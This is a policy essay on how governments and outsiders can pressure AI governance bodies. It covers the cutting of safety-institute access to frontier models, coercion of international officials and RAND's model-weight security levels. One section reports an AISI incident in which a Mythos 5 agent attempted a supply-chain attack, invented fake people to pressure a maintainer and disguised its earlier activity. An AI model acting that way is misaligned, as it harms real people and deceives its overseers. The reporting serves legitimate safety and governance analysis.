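Anthropic had a further reason to take official requests seriously. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had labelled it a "supply chain risk" to national security, making it the first American company to receive that designation. The designation arose from a dispute over the use of Anthropic's models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was retaliating against it for refusing to relax its limits on some military uses.

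In March a federal judge granted a preliminary injunction that blocked parts of the designation and a later order to end all government use of Anthropic's products. The government appealed, and the litigation continued into June. The ruling shows that a court could restrain the government quickly, but a preliminary injunction only protects one side while a case proceeds, so it did not settle whether the designation was lawful.

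On 5 June a national security directive required agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Chatham House notes that some experts saw it as a response to the court case. If they are right, the government pursued much the same aim through its purchasing after a setback in court. A supplier that depends on one large customer can lose that customer's business even after winning a lawsuit.

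A governance body can therefore be pressured through its suppliers, even if nobody pressures the body directly. RUSI argues that a company which has just received such a designation has little leverage to refuse "voluntary" arrangements with the same government. A foreign tester that relies on the company's goodwill is also vulnerable to that government's pressure on the company.

### Britain loses early access and regains it

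Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving the British institute access. It was the first Anthropic model that the institute had not tested before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The company had told the institute that no organisation outside the United States had access. The institute therefore could not check the latest version of a model family known for its hacking ability, while American organisations were already using it.

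A likely explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the American government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a senior official said Washington wanted to be sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. This aim is coherent, because a model that finds software flaws is useful to whoever has it first, and American defenders would gain time to repair their systems. But the official also said that the policy applied "because they're American companies", a reason based on who owns the models rather than how dangerous they are.

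A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, and Business Standard carried the report. The request came at a bad moment for Britain because Prime Minister Andy Burnham had spent that week at the UN General Assembly proposing a leading role for the institute in AI safety. His government played the matter down, saying the institute was still working closely with Washington and the companies.

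The reports do not fully explain what happened to Mythos 5.1. The White House official described the policy as covering every new frontier model, yet at about the same time the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Mythos 5 had also gone only to selected American organisations after a government review, and the institute was still able to test it. Washington may have been asking to test models first, rather than for a permanent ban, so that the British could test them afterwards. Anthropic declined to comment. The White House request is the most plausible cause of the gap, but nobody involved has confirmed it.

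On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its position, which the Business Times described as a sign of a softer American line on international safety work. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, and ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1.

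Narayan had lobbied for the reversal himself. NDTV Profit reported that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked how durable the arrangement was, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology has "to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but added that he was very confident the institute would be able to test the latest models. His caution was reasonable, because Britain had regained access through conversations and could lose it in later ones.

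Some evidence suggests that the episode did not frighten the institute into silence. On 23 October its researchers published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a critical study of an Anthropic model. In July, during one of the institute's own tests, the model had tried to attack real people outside the test by spreading harmful code through software that others rely on (a supply-chain attack). The researchers repeated the situation in simulations and found that the model often decided, for invalid reasons, that its targets were not real. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

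An institute trying to please its suppliers might have delayed such a paper. But this is one publication, about a model the institute already had, and outsiders cannot see which studies it chose not to begin. Before the reversal, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, wrote that any British AI strategy relying on the institute beyond the next two years "is unserious".

### Coercion, direction and disagreement

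These events differ in whether they amount to coercion. In the British case, no report mentions Washington demanding anything of the institute. The institute lost an input and had no concession to offer in return. The effect was closer to a partial blockade, since testing of one model stopped but nobody gained control over the institute's findings. The same act would have been coercion if Washington had offered to restore access in exchange for a gentler report or a weaker British law.

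The case for calling it coercion is stronger for the companies. Anthropic received the September request from a government that had shut down its models in June, kept the power to do so again, and was fighting it in court. RUSI had observed in the summer that the government can also command what a company offers voluntarily. Still, regulators everywhere attach conditions to permission, and a food inspector who closes a dirty kitchen until the owner cleans it is not considered coercive. Whether a condition is coercive depends mainly on whether the rule was public beforehand and whether someone independent can review its use. The June order did badly on the first criterion because nobody had published what would trigger it.

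The US government lawfully redirected its own AI safety institute in 2025. The US AI Safety Institute had developed tests in line with an executive order from President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. That June, Trump turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose new tasks included evaluating "adversary" AI systems and the state of international competition, Capacity Media reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained at the time that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. A year later, he signed the order against Anthropic on national security grounds.

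Wired had reported earlier in 2025 that managers were telling the institute's staff to prioritise reducing ideological bias in AI systems and work that served "America First". Many researchers may have disliked these instructions, but they came from an elected government directing an office inside one of its own departments, not from an outsider making threats. However, other countries that had planned to rely on the institute's tests had no say when its purpose changed. A global body would face the same problem if it delegated its testing to one national institute.

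Trump's September dismissal of worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme" was ordinary policy disagreement. A state that declines to join a body, or publicly argues against it, deprives the body of support but does not coerce it. Legality is a poor test of coercion, since a host state that uses visas as a threat may be acting within its rights.

### Which remedies would have helped

A body can defend itself by reducing the harm a cut would do or by making a cut less likely. The usual proposals look less impressive against the three losses of 2025 and 2026. The table gives estimates of what would have happened, since nobody tried these remedies in time.

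| Remedy | EU access, June 2026 | British access, September 2026 | US institute's mission, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access or mission fixed in national law | No | Probably not | Probably yes |
| Treaty that binds the United States | Yes, if honoured | Yes, if honoured | No |
| Several suppliers | Only with an equal model from elsewhere | No | No |
| Several funders and reserves | No | No | No |
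| Host-state agreement | No | No | No |
| Own technical capacity | Only with an equal model | Only as leverage | No |

A right of access in national law works against a reluctant company but is much less effective against another government. RUSI praises the EU AI Office's powers under Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act for resting on published rules. But even if the office had been able to use those powers in June, an American company would have faced a direct order from Washington not to comply.

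The Act's reliance on the European market is a further weakness. In *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, which discusses the first Mythos model, the law firm CMS found it unclear whether the Act covers a model that its developer blocks in Europe, even if someone uses that model to hack European systems. A similar British statute would probably have missed Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering in Britain.

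The American institute needed a different legal protection, a mission written into statute by Congress. The president could not then have replaced the mission on his own, though he could still have chosen the institute's leaders and proposed a smaller budget.

A treaty in which the United States promised not to block inspectors would have changed both access cases. It would have needed careful drafting, because an exception for national security would have excused what Washington did. The present American government is unlikely to sign such a treaty, but a narrower deal might be easier. In June 2026 Trump created a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days with some models before other trusted partners receive them. Washington could promise to finish its review within that period and then let allied institutes test each model before release. In September, this would have met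 Washington's stated security aim and delayed Britain's access to the model instead of denying it. For sudden orders like the one in June, the advance notice that the delegates in Seoul wanted would at least have let testers finish work in progress.

Having several suppliers protects a body only if no single government can command them all. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are separate companies, but all three are American, so one White House policy could be a common-cause failure for anyone who relies on them. Suppliers in other countries help with interchangeable services such as cloud computing, but not with inspecting a particular model. The British institute could download a Chinese open-weight model, which nobody could then withdraw, but testing it would reveal little about Mythos 5.1. The EU, however, wanted Mythos in June partly to find weaknesses in its own systems, and another model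 of equal skill would have been enough for that.

Money played no part in any of the three cases, so more funders would not have changed them, but it would matter a great deal to a treaty body. Suppose three governments each pay 30% of the Licensing Office's budget and the office holds one year's spending in reserve. The reserve would cover the gap for more than three years if one government stopped paying, and for about 13 months if all three did. This gives the office time to find new funders, and a funder that knows this has less reason to threaten to stop paying.

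In a host-state agreement, a government promises to admit an international body's staff, respect its premises and not interfere with its work. This is the natural defence against threats over visas or electricity. It would have been irrelevant to the British and American institutes, which work for the governments that host them. It also does not stop a third state from withholding models or imposing sanctions on the body's officials, and a host may break the agreement and seize a data centre. SWIFT's founders put its headquarters near Brussels to stay out of the rivalry between New York and London, but the United States could still use the network against others when its allies agreed.

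Of the possible remedies, governments have been most eager to build more at home. Some European lawmakers called the June order a "kill switch" and a reason for the EU to secure its own AI. A British group including the arms company BAE Systems announced plans for what it called a fully sovereign frontier model. Narayan planned to argue in the same October speech that Britain needs to develop more technology itself, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. A Canadian AI executive quoted in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* said governments elsewhere had concluded that they should work with American technology where they can and build "around what we can't".

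This is what Drezner's argument predicts, since every use of a chokepoint gives its targets a reason to escape it. But most of these plans are still announcements, and the institute would have learned nothing about an American model from a British one. A British model would have been useful as leverage, because it would have given Washington something to lose. The institute already has more modest leverage, because it is well funded and experienced, and American developers benefit when it finds their mistakes. That may have helped Narayan's lobbying succeed, although neither government has said what persuaded the White House.

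## Pressure on the people who decide

An outsider who cuts off a governance body's money or machines has to contend with the whole institution. It is often easier to pressure one of the few people who can sign, vote or publish in its name, such as the director of the hypothetical Licensing Office.

A single official is easier to coerce than the member states together because she bears all the harm threatened against her but little of the damage that giving in would do. Suppose a false licence would do 1,000 points of harm to the office's member states in total. The director's own share of that loss, together with her guilt and her risk of prosecution, is perhaps 40. A gang then threatens her son. She rates the harm at 300 points and sees one chance in five that the gang means it, so the expected harm from refusing is 0.2 × 300 = 60. Since 60 is more than 40, on this reckoning she signs, although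 the member states together would have refused because they would bear the full loss. Many people would refuse anyway, but the gang can look for an official who would give in.

A director who faces blackmail may have to decide alone how to respond, because she has a strong reason to hide it from her colleagues. A threat to the office's cloud contract, by contrast, would come up at a board meeting and go into the minutes.

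Methods of pressuring an official differ in what they require. Removing her takes the cooperation of whoever can dismiss her, but not her own. With personal sanctions, a state can cut people far outside its territory off from banks and travel. A bribe gives the official a reason to keep it secret, and a bribe in the form of a well-paid job two years later is hard to tell from an ordinary career move. Blackmail requires a damaging secret, which a hacker may find in private messages. Threats of violence against an official or her family need less preparation but risk heavier punishment.

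Governments announce dismissals and sanctions, so both are well documented. Successful bribery and blackmail leave little trace, so the cases below cannot show how common those are. The cases come from a weapons inspectorate, a court, a central bank and European technology regulation because few AI bodies yet have officials worth coercing.

### José Bustani's removal

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to check that states destroy their chemical weapons. It is one of the closest existing models for an AI inspectorate. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, became its director-general in 1997. In May 2000 the member states reappointed him by acclamation to a second four-year term, ending in May 2005.

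By early 2002 the United States wanted Bustani, the OPCW's director-general, to leave. He described the pressure in letters to foreign ministers, which the OPCW's *Note by the Director-General* (2002) reproduces. In January, he wrote, American representatives asked Brazil to recall him, and Brazil replied that it had no say in his future. On 18 February an American diplomat told two members of his office that he had to leave within 30 days if he wanted to avoid damage to his reputation. After he refused to resign, the United States threatened to withhold its dues, 22% of the budget.

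According to the OPCW's *Statement by the Director-General at the Special Session* (2002), he also told delegates that the Americans had offered him a "dignified" departure, and even applause for his record, if he resigned. He said six million euros was at stake, the unpaid half of that year's American contribution, and asked whether the organisation's independence was "this cheap".

The American ambassador, Mahley (2002), gave different reasons in *Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*. He accused Bustani of deficit spending, arbitrary personnel decisions and disdain for the Executive Council, the smaller body that oversees the organisation between conferences, but conceded that the financial trouble was not solely Bustani's doing. He denied that Washington wanted to weaken the treaty and said it was trying to rescue the organisation. Bustani blamed the financial trouble on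 inadequate budgets and unpaid dues, and said auditors had found no mismanagement. He believed his real offences included trying to bring Iraq into the treaty and insisting that inspectors have the same access in every country.

The United States lost its first vote and won the second a month later, under a different counting rule.

| Vote in 2002 | For | Against | Abstaining | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
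| Executive Council, March: call on him to resign | 17 | 5 | 18 | Two-thirds of all 41 members | Failed |
| Conference of all members, April: dismiss him | 48 | 7 | 43 | Two-thirds of those voting for or against | Passed |

In the council an abstention had the same effect as a vote against the motion, but in the conference it was not counted. Bustani had warned foreign ministers about this three weeks earlier. With 48 votes in favour, 25 votes against would have kept him in office. Seven governments voted against, so 18 of the 43 that abstained could have saved him by joining them. Abstaining let them avoid openly opposing the largest contributor while in practice helping it. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Diplomatic Offensive Removes OPCW Director-General* (2002) lists only six votes against, from Brazil, China, Cuba, Iran, Mexico and Russia, but the difference would not have changed the result.

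Mahley also told the conference that on 5 April Bustani had privately offered to replace his Australian deputy, whose term was about to end, with an American "freely chosen by the United States". The United States refused the offer and then quoted it against him. If Mahley described it fairly, Bustani was willing to trade a senior post to keep his own while publicly defending his independence. Officials who bargain in secret with a state that threatens them also give that state more to use against them.

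Bustani appealed to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies. The tribunal annulled his dismissal in July 2003 in *Judgment No. 2232*. It held that the independence of international officials is essential to the organisations they serve, and that a fixed term helps protect it. If member states could end that term whenever they liked, officials would be vulnerable to pressure and political change. The tribunal accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after a hearing before an independent and impartial body, which Bustani had not been given.

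The judges did not rule on the alleged threat to withhold dues, because they had already found the dismissal unlawful. But they wrote that the conference "felt bound" to dismiss him at Washington's insistent request. They awarded him his lost pay up to May 2005, €5,000 in costs and €50,000 for moral injury. He had asked for €1 million for the injury, which he intended to return to the organisation for a programme to help developing countries.

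By then he had been out of office for almost 15 months, and he did not ask to return. The OPCW had to pay the compensation, and the United States had already got what it wanted. A tribunal would protect the head of an AI inspectorate much better if it could suspend a dismissal until it had heard the case.

### Sanctions on International Criminal Court officials

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people accused of war crimes and other grave offences. Neither the United States nor Israel is a member. On 6 February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on the court's officials. His reason, quoted in Briefly's *Credit cards cancelled, Google accounts closed*, was that the court had taken "illegitimate and baseless actions targeting America and our close ally Israel".

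US sanctions on the International Criminal Court began with its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, and had reached 11 officials by early 2026. On 18 August the United States added the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer, according to UN experts (2026), who called for the measures to end. The United States sanctioned some officials for particular decisions. JusticeInfo's *Life under sanctions* notes that two of the sanctioned judges had authorised an investigation in Afghanistan that included alleged crimes by American servicemen. Two others had approved arrest warrants for the Israeli leaders Benjamin Netanyahu and Yoav Gallant.

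American companies that provide services to a sanctioned official risk fines, and their staff risk prison. Newsday reported that Khan lost his bank accounts and that Microsoft cancelled his court email address. Microsoft has denied suspending its services to the court itself. Judge Beti Hohler, a Slovenian, told members of the European Parliament that she lost all her credit cards at once and sometimes could not buy a plane ticket or subscribe to a news site. Her Canadian colleague Kimberly Prost lost access to her Google and Amazon accounts.

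The effects extend well beyond American firms. Courthouse News reported that some banks outside the United States had closed officials' accounts, and that some officials said their children had lost American visas. *‘Financial death penalty’* (Asem, 2026) describes a complaint filed in New York, according to which three judges lost their health insurance. The order also prohibits American companies from doing business with officials' relatives, according to Verfassungsblog (2025). This applies the previous section's chokepoint method to individuals, and it reaches their families without any threat of violence.

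The court condemned Trump's order and said it stood by its staff. The Jerusalem Post reported that the court's judges have said the sanctions will not influence their decisions. The new round of sanctions, 18 months after the first, suggests that Washington had not got everything it wanted. But the judges' assurance is hard to check, because a judge who became more cautious would be unlikely to say so, and outsiders cannot count the lawyers who decided not to apply to work there.

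### The visa bans of December 2025

On 23 December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. The best known was Thierry Breton, formerly the European Commission's top technology regulator. The others worked for organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. They included the two leaders of HateAid, a German group that the department said had helped enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

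The department accused the five of leading "organized efforts to coerce American platforms" into suppressing American views, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project (2025). To bar them, the department relied on a law that lets it exclude foreigners whose entry could have serious adverse consequences for foreign policy. Sarah Rogers, a senior official, said the bans reinforced a "red line" against foreign censorship of Americans (TRT World, *US imposes visa bans on five individuals accused of censoring ‘American viewpoints’*, 2025). The department acknowledged that the conduct "may have been legal, and even socially acceptable" in the targets' own countries (Mitchell, *Trump Bars Global Censorship Agents From Entering US*, 2025).

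France and Germany called the bans intimidation, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Sanctions Former EU Official, Others in Swipe at Europe* (2025). Breton called his ban a "witch hunt" (Bahgat, 2025, *US bans ex-EU commissioner, others over social media rules*). HateAid's leaders said in a statement, "We will not be intimidated" (SaharaReporters, 2025).

A visa ban is much milder than the sanctions on the judges, and every state may decide whom to admit. This case is unusual because Breton had already left the Commission and had no decision left to change. The ban could still affect officials who do have decisions to make. American officials said that the list could grow if such activities continued, according to Particle News. The Commission also enforces the AI Act, so an official working on an American developer's case might reasonably worry about what a ban would mean for a daughter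 at an American university. As with other silent pressure, any such effect would be hard to detect.

### AI systems as a source of pressure

AI agents have so far come closest to this kind of pressure by accident. During the British AI Security Institute's tests in July 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack that depended on persuading the volunteer who maintained a piece of open-source software to accept a change containing malicious code. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent researched the project's maintainers and invented several people to press for approval, but the volunteer refused.

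A student, Sinan Can Demir, had warned him about the code. Two fake accounts argued with Demir in public, one of them posing as an ordinary user who had reviewed the change independently. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reported that Demir did not know he was arguing with an AI agent and began to doubt his own conclusion until he ran the code in a sandbox. The agent also rewrote its earlier activity to look harmless.

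This was deception and social pressure rather than coercion, because the agent did not threaten anyone with harm. Its target was a software developer with no public authority. The institute had given the agents open internet access and switched off safety filters, and some prompts misled them into believing that the task had no permitted solution. Agents took unsanctioned action in only 10 of 122 runs. The institute's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), leaves uncertain how far the model recognised that the people were real.

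Still, nobody had told the agent to deceive people. It worked out by itself who could approve the change and how to make that person feel outnumbered. Both steps would be useful against a licensing board that takes public comments. Coercing an official would also require leverage, such as stolen secrets or control over something she needs. A human criminal could supply that leverage and leave the research and the messages to the agent.

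Evidence on persuasion is stronger but less directly about coercion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated a British policy proposal on a 100-point scale, discussed it with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something else. AI models moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The model raised donations by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

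The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, responded almost instantly, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human length and speed, they did no better than coached debaters. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

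An AI licensing official is a harder target than these volunteers because she has staff, hears opposing arguments and knows the subject. The models' lead was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points instead of 7.0). Most of the effect had also faded when the researchers contacted participants again after five to ten months. That is less reassuring for a board, because it may vote the next morning and leave the licence in force for years. The experiment suggests that a board can easily remove much of the advantage of volume by accepting evidence only in writing, with a page limit and enough time for staff to check it.

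### Schelling's argument

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that being unable to do something can be an advantage. Someone who is known to be unable to comply is a poor target for threats. One of his examples is the secret ballot, where a voter who cannot prove how she voted is not worth threatening because any punishment would be unrelated to her actual vote.

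A simple calculation shows how far safeguards must limit an official's ability to comply before an outsider's threat is no longer worth making. Let *q* be the chance, as the outsider sees it, that she will comply. The outsider gains G if she complies, loses C by carrying out the threat if she refuses, and loses K either way by approaching her, which includes the risk of arrest. The threat is worth making only if qG − (1 − q)C − K is more than zero. With invented values of 100 for G, 20 for C and 5 for K, the outsider needs at least a 21% chance of compliance. If G is 1,000, a 2.5% chance is enough. A safeguard that protects the holder of a minor power may therefore be too weak for someone who controls an off switch.

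A time delay is one way to lower *q*, and banks put time locks on vaults for this reason. Suppose each licence takes effect 14 days after signature and any board member can suspend it in the meantime. A gang that had kidnapped the director's son would have to hold him for two weeks while she looked for a way to warn someone. The delay does little against slow threats, such as blackmail or financial sanctions, which can outlast it. It also doesn't suit an order to stop a dangerous model. The office could exempt such orders, but then an outsider who coerced the director into shutting down a competitor would face no delay either.

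When a decision requires joint signatures, no single official can deliver what an outsider wants. (Splitting a secret key among several holders applies the same idea to computers.) The outsider also risks discovery with each additional official they approach. If each official has a 30% chance of reporting a threat, independently of the others, an outsider has only a 24% chance of approaching four of the five board members undetected. Blocking a licence requires two members, which raises the chance of going undetected to 49%.

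A third possibility is to make coerced acts void. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state's consent already has no legal effect if someone obtained it by threatening the state's representative. A similar rule for licences would remove the outsider's gain if a court learned of the threat in time. The rule could not recover model weights that a frightened engineer had already handed over, and it would give every losing competitor an incentive to claim that someone had threatened the board.

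All of these safeguards depend on the outsider believing that the official cannot comply. Institutions usually have an emergency procedure for a lost key or an absent director, and an outsider may suspect one even where none exists. The official would then suffer for refusing to do something she could not do. Publishing the rules and rehearsing them in front of observers should make it more believable that she cannot comply, but it also shows outsiders whom they would have to approach.

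An outsider who only wants to block decisions can succeed even when no one person can approve them alone. If a licence needs both the director's signature and the board's, kidnapping the director stops the office's work. A rule that suspends every decision made under threat makes blocking even easier, because an anonymous phone call might trigger it. Deputies who can take over at once help, as does letting the remaining members continue without a threatened colleague. But lowering the number of votes needed for approval in such a case would make a takeover easier.

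When Bustani would not do what the United States wanted, it had him replaced. Inability to comply therefore protects an official better when it comes from the limits of the office, because her successor will be just as unable to comply. The United States punished Breton even though he could no longer comply with anything, which makes sense if it meant to warn his successors. Schelling's argument concerns threats meant to change the victim's own behaviour, and inability to comply gives little protection against punishment meant to warn others.

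### Protecting officials

International officials usually have legal immunity for their official acts. This would stop a host state from prosecuting the Licensing Office's director because it disliked a licence. Immunity did not protect the ICC's judges from US sanctions, because sanctions could cut them off from their banks without a trial. Immunity can also protect an official who takes bribes, so someone must be able to lift it. It would be safer to give that power to an independent tribunal than to the main funding governments, which could use it as a threat.

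Fixed terms protect officials from dismissal, and a term that cannot be renewed also removes the temptation to please whoever decides on reappointment. The OPCW, by contrast, allowed one renewal. The drawback of long terms is that an incompetent director also stays in office.

The dispute over Lisa Cook is the best recent test of tenure protection. Cook is one of the US Federal Reserve's seven governors. They serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump said he was removing her over allegations of mortgage fraud. She denied them and had not been charged with a crime, and she was the first sitting governor a president had fired, KATC reported. Cook, whose term was due to run until 2038, sued and kept her seat while the case continued.

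On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled five to four in favour of Lisa Cook, the Federal Reserve governor the president had tried to fire. The president had not given her enough notice or a chance to respond, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Blocks President From Firing Federal Reserve Governor Lisa Cook* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that accepting any of the government's arguments would turn protection from removal without cause into "at-will employment", according to JURIST's *US Supreme Court limits president’s authority to fire federal reserve governor* (2026).

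Cook's tenure protected her better than Bustani's did, mainly because the courts acted before she had to leave. But the decision rested on a single vote and applies only until the litigation ends (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Trump v. Cook*, 2026). In both cases the judges objected to the lack of a proper hearing, so a more patient government could hold one and try again. Even an official who wins may spend ten months in court defending her private finances, which could discourage others from defying the president.

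Most American regulators no longer have this protection. In a separate ruling on the same day, the court voted six to three to overturn the precedent that had let Congress require a cause for dismissing members of independent agencies (Mueller, 2026, *Supreme Court says Trump can't fire Fed governor*). Fortune (2026) described the Federal Reserve as the one important exception, and Roberts had linked its protection to the country's tradition of central banking. If Congress created an American AI commission with fixed terms, the president could probably dismiss its members at will. A treaty body would have its own rules, but its member states could ignore them, as the OPCW's members did, unless a court could stop them in time.

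Secret ballots address the kind of pressure that the ICC's judges faced. If outsiders cannot tell who supported a decision, they must punish the whole board or guess whom to punish. Secrecy also makes bribery less attractive, because the briber cannot check how the member voted. The European Central Bank similarly publishes accounts of its interest-rate meetings without naming who voted which way, which helps to shield national central bankers from their own governments.

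Votes are hard to keep secret on a board of five. A unanimous vote reveals everyone's position, and a member can reveal hers by what she says in the meeting. Secrecy also greatly weakens accountability. Nobody outside could see that a member always sided with the developer who later hired her, and a government could sell its vote without its own citizens knowing. Bustani valued openness for this reason. He told delegates that he had refused to resign so that every member state could declare its position publicly and take responsibility for it.

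A board could publish its reasons and vote totals immediately but wait years to reveal how each member voted. The delay would weaken threats, because someone threatening a member would have to wait to learn whom to punish, but a patient state could still retaliate once the votes were released. An independent auditor with immediate access to the individual votes could look for suspicious patterns. The auditor would then be worth coercing too, although this would reveal only how members had voted and would not give an outsider the power to approve a licence.

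Guards, secure homes and protected phones make officials harder to kidnap or hack. Their families need protection too, since they are often easier targets. Officials also need a way to report threats without fear of losing their jobs, or they will hide them. Personal security is expensive and intrusive, and if the host state supplies the guards, it can closely observe the director's life.

The ICC's experience suggests adding some less familiar protections to the list. A governance body could arrange in advance for salaries, health insurance and email that no single foreign government can cut off, and promise to compensate officials and their relatives for losses caused by their work. If the director in the opening example faced a loss of money instead of harm to her son, full compensation would leave her with almost nothing to lose by refusing. Money cannot make up for harm to a child, so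 the better protection against that threat is to ensure that her signature alone cannot release anything an outsider would want.

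## Theft, sabotage and military attack

An attacker who cannot intimidate or bribe the people in charge of a governance body can attack its machines instead, to copy what the body holds, corrupt what it certifies, or stop it from working. To steal a large file, the attacker has to get in only once, and nobody can undo the loss. Corrupting certifications requires staying undetected for as long as the false certifications are useful. Stopping the body's work requires neither access to its machines nor stealth.

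The evidence on theft is expert judgement and a draft standard for AI companies. The evidence on forgery comes from an internet company that failed in 2011, and the evidence on stoppage comes from data centres that Iran struck in 2026. The two deterrence schemes discussed last are proposals.

### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) is the usual yardstick for protection against theft. It lists 38 ways to steal a model, from guessing passwords to bribery, extortion, armed break-in and military takeover. RAND, an American research organisation, asked about 30 experts how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker. It then defined five security levels, each meant to stop one more class than the one below.

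| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multi-factor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers trying their luck | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes them hard to copy, two independent layers of security |
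| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network, personal protection for key staff, eight independent layers |

The hardware limit in SL4 relies on the model weights being a very large file. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, a thief could copy two terabytes of weights in under three minutes. If the hardware lets out only one megabyte per second, copying them takes 23 days, and at ten kilobytes per second it takes more than six years. A stolen password doesn't help, because no software setting can raise the limit. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful, while others thought it would fail and get in the way of legitimate work.

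RAND also warns that strong defences against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defences against another. It sorts 38 attack methods into nine categories. If each category gave a thief an independent 5% chance of success, the overall chance would be 37%, and a perfect defence against one category would lower it only to 34%. A governance body that spends its whole security budget on firewalls therefore remains vulnerable to theft by a bribed technician.

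The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's best hackers. In 2024 RAND concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

### How secure the developers are

Companies keep the details of their security private, so outsiders have to rely on partial statements. Anthropic made one of the clearest in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections, roughly equivalent to SL3, against sophisticated non-state attackers. It did not claim that these would stop a state programme aimed specifically at the company.

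SL5 was still a plan in 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of its requirements, meant to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. The standard is meant to protect against an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts working for years, up to $1 billion, and skills years ahead of public knowledge. Current hardware falls short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the computer's main processor to help protect a model in memory, and the makers of commercial AI chips do not promise security against physical attacks.

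A central project would need most of what the draft describes. Its network would have no connection to the outside world. Within it, the weights would be stored in enclaves, each confined to one building and running only code that staff had tested and signed. Traffic between sites would pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one would not expose it. Two people would have to approve any critical operation on a protected model. Large files would leave an enclave only on encrypted physical media, which might make it impractical to train one model across distant sites.

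*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues that companies cannot defend against these threats alone. Only governments have the necessary powers, and a company pays the full cost of the highest security while the whole country shares the benefit. A national AGI project could draw on its government's money, guards and security clearances.

Vetting would be much harder for an international body. If the host state's intelligence service vets everyone, it can veto appointments and will hold a file of every employee's secrets. If each member state vets its own citizens, a hostile member can clear its own spies, and RAND lists planting job candidates as a method of theft. RAND also mostly assumes a foreign thief working in secret. It says theft will be much harder to prevent in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. The hypothetical Licensing Office would face this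 problem if its host state were hostile.

Securing a model's weights doesn't protect the ideas behind them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a valuable technique may exist in source code, documents and people's heads, and that some techniques can leak in a short conversation. A multinational consortium would teach such techniques to engineers from rival countries, many of whom would eventually go home.

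According to RAND, at least one leading model had already leaked irreversibly by 2024. Whoever holds stolen weights can run the model without safeguards or monitoring. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) therefore recommends that an American project plan for stolen weights and threats of military action. A body that only inspects can avoid much of the danger by leaving the weights with the developer, but its signing key will still be worth stealing.

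### DigiNotar and the forged certificates

The case of DigiNotar, a Dutch company, shows what a thief can do with a certifier's signature. DigiNotar was a certificate authority, which vouches for the identity of websites. When someone opens Gmail, the browser checks a digital certificate signed by such an authority to confirm that it has reached Google and not an impostor. Browsers trust many authorities, and in 2011 any one of them could vouch for almost any site, so each was a single point of failure even for websites that had never dealt with it.

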